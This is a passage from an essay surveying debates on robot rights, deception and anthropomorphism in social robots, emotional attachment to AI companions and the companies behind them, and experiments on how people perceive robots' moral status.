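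Arzu Formanek, a doctoral researcher at Vienna whom Coeckelbergh co-supervises, thinks the discussion of indirect protection depends too much on examples like the kicked robot dog. In her 2024 abstract, on Aarhus University's *Future Responsibilities* page, she argues that new AI systems will let people interact with robots in many ways, and that philosophers lack a way to tell use from abuse. The man who kicked Spot was demonstrating its balance, and a physiotherapist might want patients to punch a robot to rebuild their strength. Formanek proposes to distinguish use from abuse with OASIS, a framework that Seibt has used to classify forms of human-robot collaboration, but she does not explain in the abstract where the line would fall. Sparrow can handle both cases by asking about motives, while a law like Mamak's, which is based on a robot's shape, would need a list of exceptions.

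### Rights as social and legal rules

Legislators might also give robots legal standing because it is useful, regardless of what robots are like or whether it improves anyone's character. Gellers proposed an ecological framework at the 2020 workshop and drew on animal and environmental law in his book *Rights for Robots*, published the same year. Environmental law is a promising precedent for rights that don't depend on consciousness. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act for it, and nobody had to show that the river was aware of anything. But people roughly agree on what a healthy river is. A guardian for the care-home robot would have to work out what was good for the robot rather than its owner, and it is hard to see what that could be.

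Fabio Fossa's contribution to the 2018 proceedings concerned *legal fictions*, statements that lawyers treat as true for some purpose although they know them to be false. In 2022, Amedeo Santosuosso proposed limited legal personality. Legal personality can be partial, as it is for companies, which cannot marry or vote. A robot might, for instance, hold a fund from which people it had injured could claim compensation, and have no other legal powers.

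It is hard to find a task that requires the robot to be a person. According to Tampere University's *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?*, a commentary on the European proposal for "electronic persons", lawmakers could introduce strict liability, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and public registration numbers without the new category, and they already do much of this for cars.

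Federico Cabitza presented a more general theory in 2024, in a co-authored paper for Gunkel's workshop. (The programme prints his abstract under the title of Mamak's paper, apparently by mistake.) According to this theory, all rights, including human rights, are regulations that a society imposes to keep behaviour orderly, and society uses the holder of a right as a proxy to restrain everyone else. Rights for sex robots, for example, would restrain people who might otherwise come to see abuse of humans as normal. Cabitza and his co-authors describe rights for objects that people bond with as part of human "self-domestication".

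Cabitza's theory explains well how something that feels nothing could have a right, but it works much less well for people whom a society has excluded. If rights are only what a society imposes, an abolitionist who said that slaves had rights their society refused to recognise was mistaken. The theory is therefore better as an account of legal rights than of moral ones.

An argument by Aybike Tunç, a legal scholar in Ankara, has a similar problem. In her abstract for the same workshop, she draws on Hannah Arendt to argue that AI systems, conscious or not, will have legal rights only if people admit them to their communities. She gives newborn babies as an example of unconscious rights-holders, but newborns feel pain, so companies would be a better example. Arendt was thinking of stateless refugees who lost their rights when no country would take them, which she considered a catastrophe. Tunç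 may well be right about how legal rights arise, but a community could accept her account and still have no reason to admit a robot.

### The case against

Bryson's 2010 book chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, gives a fuller version of the argument in her 2018 keynote on the hazards of anthropomorphising robots. Bryson argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence, so nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She thinks that humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads individuals and institutions to misallocate resources and responsibility. For example, if the care-home robot passes over a thirsty resident and staff say it forgot him, nobody may think to check how the manager set its route.

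Friedman worries about what will happen to people who mistreat humanoids, while Bryson worries about the effect on people of treating them as persons. Both could be right, since a legislature could forbid the public beating of humanoids without describing them as persons. It would probably do better not to call this protection a right.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue more broadly against robot rights in a full journal paper, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They repeat the metaphysical claim Birhane and van Dijk made in 2020, that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights. Their ethical claim is that machines already harm the most marginalised people, so public debate should concentrate on limiting machines. They add that supposedly autonomous systems depend on exploited human labour, which talk of a robot's own rights tends to hide.

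They compare legal rights for robots with corporate rights, which they say have often undermined elections and the rights of workers and consumers. They fear that companies will program products to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for the damage. They also point to gun owners in the United States, who are often intensely attached to their weapons and whose rights the Supreme Court has put above public safety.

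The metaphysical claim must be about moral rights, because companies have legal rights, as the comparison with corporate rights assumes. It depends on a theory of embodied human cognition that a believer in machine consciousness will reject. The legal argument does not depend on a theory of mind and is more persuasive. If delivery robots had a right to use the pavement, their owner could invoke it against a council that wanted to clear the way for wheelchairs. But this argument applies to some proposals more than others. A ban on beating humanoids in public, for example, would not excuse a manufacturer whose humanoid injured somebody.

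### Should robots be slaves?

Bryson's title is harsher than her argument, which is that robots should be servants that people own and that nobody should present them as anything more. Gunkel answered at Helsinki in 2022 with "Robots Should Not Be Slaves". According to the printed abstract, he objects to using human servitude as a moral and legal framework for machines, a practice he considers widespread and full of unintended consequences. He was not calling for existing robots to be freed, though the title might suggest it.

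The framework attracts lawyers because Roman law treated a slave as property yet allowed him to do business on his master's behalf, which seems convenient for a machine that acts but is not a person. Gunkel is also dissatisfied with the choice between persons and things. In a 2020 essay on robot rights in The MIT Press Reader, he wrote that both sides of the debate divide the world into persons and property, which he considers arguably arbitrary and specific to certain cultures. Slavery blurs that division, but he does not want to escape it by making robots slaves.

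Birhane and van Dijk dislike the slogan for another reason. Slaves are human beings whom other people have dehumanised, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already humanised it. This objection is especially awkward for Bryson because she warns against humanising robots. She could replace "slaves" with "appliances" without weakening her argument. Gunkel would still object to her treating robots simply as property, but the dispute would no longer be about slavery.

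### A survey in Bulgaria

The slogan reappeared in 2024 in the title of a survey by Gunkel and Stanislav Ivanov, a professor at Varna University of Management. They used Gunkel's can/should grid to ask 215 people in Bulgaria about 26 rights and obligations. According to the abstract, on Aarhus University's *Perceptions of Robots* page, respondents thought robots neither could nor should have rights. They would deny robots the right to own property, strike, draw a salary, vote or reproduce, but would oblige them to follow regulations and respect humans. Ivanov and Gunkel describe this combination of duties without rights as seeing robots as slaves. The respondents may not have thought of it that way, since people also expect lifts to comply with safety regulations.

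People with training in law, robotics, AI or computer science gave similar answers to everyone else. Demographics made no difference either, but general attitudes towards robots and AI did. This suggests that people answered more from a broad liking or distrust of robots than from a view about each right.

Respondents also did not fully separate the rights robots can have from the rights they should have. They may have been confused, or the grid may be less natural than it looks. Linking the two may also have been reasonable, since Danaher had argued in 2017 that the rights robots can have largely determine the rights they should have.

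A sample of 215 is small for conclusions about a whole country, and results may depend on which rights researchers ask about. For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, researchers in the Netherlands surveyed a larger online sample of 439 people and also asked for their reasons. They found that the rights fell into two groups, sociopolitical rights and rights specific to robots. A respondent who would deny robots the vote may still support their right to maintenance or electricity.

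Legislators can use opinion surveys to learn which laws people would accept, but a survey can't establish whether a robot has moral status, just as a poll of slaveholders could not have settled the status of slaves. Gunkel helped to collect these answers, but they are weak evidence against his relational account, because the questions were about robots in general and his theory concerns encounters with particular ones. For example, a resident who ticked "no" to every right on the list might still shout at a visitor for kicking the robot that brings her water.

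## Attachment, deception and the appearance of a social partner

The resident who shouts at the visitor is treating the robot as someone rather than something. She may be mistaken about what it is, and its makers may have misled her by giving it eyes and a voice. Or she may have noticed something real about the robot.

If she is mistaken, her anger is not evidence that the visitor wronged the robot. If the makers misled her, they wronged her by means of the robot. If she noticed something real, such as a capacity to feel the kick, the robot would be a moral patient. The ability to stop talking when she starts would not be enough, at least on a property-based account. Relational theorists can give her response more weight, because they think appearances matter morally in themselves, but they then have to answer Gorr's criticisms.

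### Deception, self-deception and make-believe

A robot's design deceives someone if the robot's looks or behaviour give that person a false belief about what it is or can do, even if the designer did not intend this. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, defended a similar view with Noel Sharkey in a journal article some years after her 2016 plenary on vulnerable users. (Plenaries from that year appear only as abstracts in the proceedings, *What Social Robots Can and Should Do*.) The Sharkeys focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver, and judge the deception by the harm it does. A resident with dementia who mistakes a robotic seal for a live animal is equally wrong whether or not the engineer intended the mistake, though the engineer's intentions still affect how much he is to blame.

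Deception by design also requires that the design cause the false belief. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates the human-likeness that designers build into a robot, *anthropomimesis*, from the human-likeness that users perceive in it. People name even robot vacuum cleaners that have no face. If an owner came to believe that her vacuum cleaner loved her, changing its design would probably achieve little, and someone should explain to her how it works. But if a robot tells its owner that it loves her, the manufacturer should change what the robot says.

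In self-deception, a person has the evidence but avoids facing it because the false belief is pleasant. For example, a widower has watched a technician replace his robot's circuit board, yet still insists that the robot worries about him at night. The makers may have encouraged this belief, but he is also deceiving himself.

*Make-believe* involves no false belief. In the abstract of their paper for the 2020 proceedings, Matthew Rueben, Eitan Rothberg and Maja Matarić ask how people can treat a robot as if it were a dog, or had emotions, while believing that robots cannot really have such traits. They answer with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which objects serve as props in a game. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump behind the bush makes it true in the game that a bear is lurking there, even if nobody has seen it yet. In the same way, a low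 battery can make it true in the game that the care-home robot is tired. A resident who says "he's tired, put him to bed" and plugs it in is not confused, and the game helps her remember to charge it.

In a related account by the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer, a social robot depicts a social being, as a toy dog depicts a dog. Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* gives the example of a small dinosaur robot that closes its eyes as if content when someone pats it. When it freezes, the same person flips it over to check the batteries. Someone who believed the dinosaur was alive would have been alarmed. So people who behave socially towards a robot may be deceived much less often than their behaviour suggests. But not everyone can switch so easily between treating a robot as a companion and treating it as a machine,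 and it is harder to step out of a pretence that goes on all day in one's own room than out of one that lasts an hour at the theatre.

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006, in a well-known passage that Fischer quotes in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, that insofar as robots make people happier only by deceiving them about what robots really are, robots do not improve their lives and can even be said to harm them. This argument does not cover people who benefit from make-believe, since they know what the robot is. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine's 2025 doctoral thesis in law, describes an experiment in which students disclosed personal information and received validating replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot benefited as much as those who thought they were talking to a person, which suggests that the benefit did not depend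 on believing that a human being was listening. Both groups were in fact talking to people, however, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot's replies would have been good enough.

Danaher, the ethical behaviourist, thinks a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks usually doesn't deceive anyone in a worrying way. He worries more about robots that conceal what they can do, which he compares to betrayal. One can share that worry without being a behaviourist, because a robot that lowers its eyelids while its microphone keeps recording can deceive even a resident who knows it feels nothing.

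Deception by a social robot may also damage a resident's trust in the people around her. *Social Robots Between Trust and Deception* (Dario, Ciuti and colleagues, 2022), a six-page paper in the Helsinki proceedings, considers the subject in relation to institutions and practices. What an institution's staff say about a robot can add to the impression its appearance gives. If a nurse introduces the robot as "your new friend", the resident may believe it because she trusts nurses, whatever the robot looks like. If she later learns that the robot has been sending reports to the manager, she may confide less in the nurse as well.

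### Sentimentality

People can also be at fault for what they feel, even if nobody has deceived them. Sparrow argued in 2002 that owners of robot pets must delude themselves to benefit much from them, and that this is a deplorable kind of sentimentality. Raffaele Rodogno, a philosopher at Aarhus, replied at the first Robophilosophy meeting in 2014. In the abstract of his paper, he defines a sentimental person as someone who misrepresents the world to indulge certain feelings. He focuses on elderly people's affection for robots such as the seal Paro.

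Rodogno compares this affection to the grief of readers who cry over Anna Karenina although they know she never existed, a case of the *paradox of fiction*. If their grief is genuine and they have not misrepresented anything, then a resident's fondness for Paro can be genuine too, without being sentimental. Rodogno grants that some cases may involve sentimentality, but argues that it is not always wrong, and that when it is vicious, something else makes it so. One example would be a son who tells himself that his mother is happy with her seal so that he doesn't have to visit her.

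The comparison with fiction is convincing only for residents who know that Paro is a machine, because readers of fiction, in Rodogno's account, explicitly represent the characters as imaginary. A resident with dementia who believes that Paro is alive is not being sentimental either, since she has not misrepresented anything *in order to* enjoy her feelings. She has been deceived, and giving her the robot cannot be excused by comparing her to a reader of fiction.

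Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, went further and denied that sentimentality is at issue in these relations at all. He still worried that if substitutes for companionship become widespread, people may lose valuable forms of life that help to define who they are. This seems a better objection than sentimentality, because it applies even if every owner of a robot pet is clear-headed about it. Caring for a real dog involves getting up early and eventually burying it, and someone who has only owned a robot dog has missed this.

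None of this gives Paro moral status, just as readers' tears don't give Anna Karenina rights. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (Sweeney, 2021) uses a comparison with fiction to argue that emotional reactions to robots can be important to their usefulness without directly indicating that robots deserve moral consideration.

### Sociomorphing

All these accounts rest on the assumption that a person who treats a robot socially attributes to it something it lacks. Johanna Seibt, Christina Vestergaard and Malene Flensborg Damholdt challenged this assumption in "Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing", a full paper in the 2020 proceedings.

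Seibt and her colleagues begin with a wide notion of social interaction, on which the parties can differ greatly, as a person does from a dog or a baby. On a narrower notion, which requires both parties to have human capacities, anyone who sincerely greets a robot must be imagining such capacities in it. But a robot may have real capacities that matter in an interaction, such as turning towards whoever is speaking. People can perceive these capacities directly, perhaps without being aware of it, and adjust their behaviour to them. Seibt and her colleagues call this perception of a robot's actual, non-human social capacities *sociomorphing*. They accept that people also anthropomorphise robots, projecting human capacities onto them, but they object to researchers assuming this by default.

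Sociomorphing takes many forms, and each may feel different to the person involved. The authors sketch the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions (OASIS), the framework that Formanek later took up, to classify these experiences.

Suppose a care-home robot brings a resident a glass of water. She says good morning, and it turns its head and answers. She takes the glass and thanks it, and it waits until her hand is clear before rolling away. A researcher who thinks in terms of anthropomorphising would say that she imagines kindness in the robot's help and tact in its pause, when it has neither. A researcher who thinks in terms of sociomorphing would say that she has correctly noticed that the robot registers speech, takes turns and keeps track of her hand. On this view, her "thank you" signals that the exchange is over, and the robot responds to that signal.

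Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so an observer can't tell from this exchange alone which is true. It would help to see how she reacts when something goes wrong. If the robot leaves without answering and she wonders whether she has offended it, she was probably anthropomorphising. If she repeats herself more loudly, she may well have a fairly accurate idea of what it can do.

Under this distinction, a resident's thanks would not show that she believes something false, so studies that count friendly behaviour as evidence of deception would overstate how many people robots deceive. The distinction would not excuse a manufacturer whose robot says "I missed you". Because the resident is right that the robot listens for her voice, she may even be more easily deceived into believing that it cares what she says.

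Sociomorphing would not by itself make a robot a moral patient. The capacities a person perceives in the robot are real, but a robot can take turns without being able to suffer. The wide notion of sociality also needs a limit, because an automatic door waits until people are clear of it too. Calling that a social capacity would leave the term with little meaning. If the door has no social capacity, Seibt and her colleagues need to explain what the robot has that the door lacks, ideally without relying on the robot's face.

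### In love with a corporation

According to Harvard's D3 Institute, psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people want to stay close to the other party, feel distress at losing it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to explore the world on their own. The researcher De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. The evidence includes a study of 14 users of Replika, an app for creating a virtual companion. A sample that small can show that some users become attached, but not how common this is.

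The CNRS, France's national research centre, points out that people have long been attached to dolls, locomotives and even Hoovers, but it sees something newer in social robot designers' efforts to nurture the illusion of a special bond. At the 2020 meeting, *In Love with a Corporation without Knowing It* (Boine, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2020) asked who the other party to that bond is. According to the abstract, most areas of law assume that people have free will and express it by consenting. The paper questions whether consent means much in a one-sided relationship with a fictional partner, and argues that policy should protect consumers from robotics companies' power over them.

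Suppose a resident buys her own companion robot and pays a monthly subscription. She becomes attached to the robot, but it has no attachment to her, and the company is bound to her only by a contract it drafted. She gets companionship in the evenings. The company gets her fee, possibly her data, and a customer who would find it painful to leave. It can change the robot's voice or raise the price overnight, and she has no comparable power over it. She consented when she bought the robot, before she was attached to it. In her thesis, Boine asks whether people should be free to enter relationships in which they may later not be free.

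*On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, from Literary Hub, discusses the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI voice assistant, and asks what would happen if the assistant would no longer run on his device unless he paid for an upgrade. Replika's users experienced a similar emotional loss in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play for adults as well as children after Italy's data protection authority intervened to protect children. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) reports that users with romantic connections to their companions were devastated, and that Replika felt the need to post suicide prevention information. The company later restored the feature for people who had come to rely on it.

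Most Replika users already know that they are dealing with a machine, so telling them this would add little. Boine lists four other things that companies know and users may not: what the company wants, when its system is being used to influence them, which techniques it uses, and what information it holds about them. If the resident tries to cancel and her robot says it will be lonely, she may know that it can't be lonely without knowing that the company tested several sentences on other customers and kept the one that stopped most of them from leaving.

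Boine defines manipulation as using someone as a means against themselves. The definition fits this case well, since the company would be using the resident's affection to keep her paying. Boine proposes banning AI systems that use techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge, if these are likely to lead the person to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that serves an operator's interests. The ban may be too broad. Few customers know why a shop puts its bread at the back, and defenders of the ban would need to explain why an equally obscure but harmless technique should be illegal for AI systems. Boine leaves harm out of the test because she considers manipulation harmful in itself and its effects hard to measure.

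She also rejects the idea that only people with impaired judgement need protection. Sharkey's concern for vulnerable users is well founded, since a child or a resident with dementia is easier to deceive. But the adults devastated by Replika's changes had not been deceived about what their companions were. Their attachment made them vulnerable, and almost anyone could become attached in the same way.

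The company wrongs its customer in all these cases, whether or not the robot is a moral patient. A law against exploiting attachment would protect the robot only indirectly, if at all. It might even require the company to keep an old robot running for its owner's sake.

The theologian Jordan Wales raised a different difficulty in a 2020 full paper on "apparently personal robots". Such robots invite empathy, yet people buy them as tools. An owner who feels this empathy but orders the robot about anyway is practising how to use someone who seems to be a person, while an owner who learns to feel nothing is practising indifference to apparent persons. Drawing on Augustine, Wales suggests that owners direct their empathy through the robot to the real people whose words and movements trained it. The suggestion is attractive because those people exist, but it is a lot to expect of owners making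 routine requests. Like the "cruel habits" argument, the dilemma needs evidence about how people go on to treat each other.

### What the experiments measure

Psychologists at the conferences have studied *perceived moral patiency*, the extent to which people see a robot as deserving moral consideration. In 2016 Dennis Küster and Aleksandra Świderska presented a short paper on what drives how people perceive moral actions towards humans and robots. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska 2020) reports in full their later experiment, which used pictures of human and robotic figures, some of them visibly harmed. Participants attributed more mind to the harmed figures than to the unharmed ones.

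This result shows why perceived patiency is not the same as patiency. A picture of a damaged robot contains no more evidence of a mind than a picture of the same robot intact, yet people attributed more mind to the damaged one. They seem to have inferred from the harm that there was someone who could suffer it. If the visitor's kick dents the robot, the residents may likewise credit it with more feeling than they did the day before, although nothing else about it has changed.

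At Helsinki in 2022, Jaime Banks, Kevin Koban and Brad Haggadone reported an online experiment in which participants reacted to people treating a robot morally or immorally. The researchers measured how far participants saw the robot as a moral patient and as a moral agent, and how much they trusted it. The *moral typecasting* hypothesis predicts that people see others either as doers of good and evil or as recipients of it, so a robot that seems more of an agent should seem less of a patient. According to the abstract, participants who saw the robot as more of a patient instead tended to see it as more of an agent and to trust it more, whether people treated it well or badly. Perhaps some participants were more willing to attribute any quality to robots. The link with trust is worrying if it holds outside the experiment, because a company could make its robot more trusted by making it look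 easier to hurt.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, reanalysed 1,395 stories that 465 people had written about how humans might treat social robots morally or immorally. She found that perceived patiency was largely the same across robots of different shapes, which counts against the expectation that people sympathise mainly with humanoids. Mamak could reply that written stories are weak evidence of how shocked people would be to watch someone attack a humanoid. The task may also have reduced the differences between robots, since it asked everyone to imagine the robot as a recipient of good or bad treatment.

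In a study from the Dublin meeting, Katharina Kühne and her colleagues tested whether the colour red makes robots more attractive, as other research had found it does for people. Their abstract appears in the blog post *The Red Attraction Effect*. Online, 44 heterosexual women rated 16 images of moderately and highly humanlike robots for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness and how much they would spend to rent the robot. The researchers found no evidence of a red effect, and female-looking robots got higher ratings overall. They suggest that humanoid robots may form a category of their own while people still perceive them as social agents. This would fit the theory of sociomorphing, but a null result from 44 people can't establish it, because the study could easily have missed a small effect.

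At the 2024 meeting, Kühne and several of the same colleagues had also presented an online study of how close people like to stand to robots. The 66 participants preferred to keep their distance and liked the most humanlike robot less. A more human appearance therefore doesn't reliably make a robot more appealing, at least to strangers viewing it on a screen. Attachment to a companion robot develops over months of living with it. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024) has recommended large, long-term studies of the relationships people form with their own robots in realistic situations.
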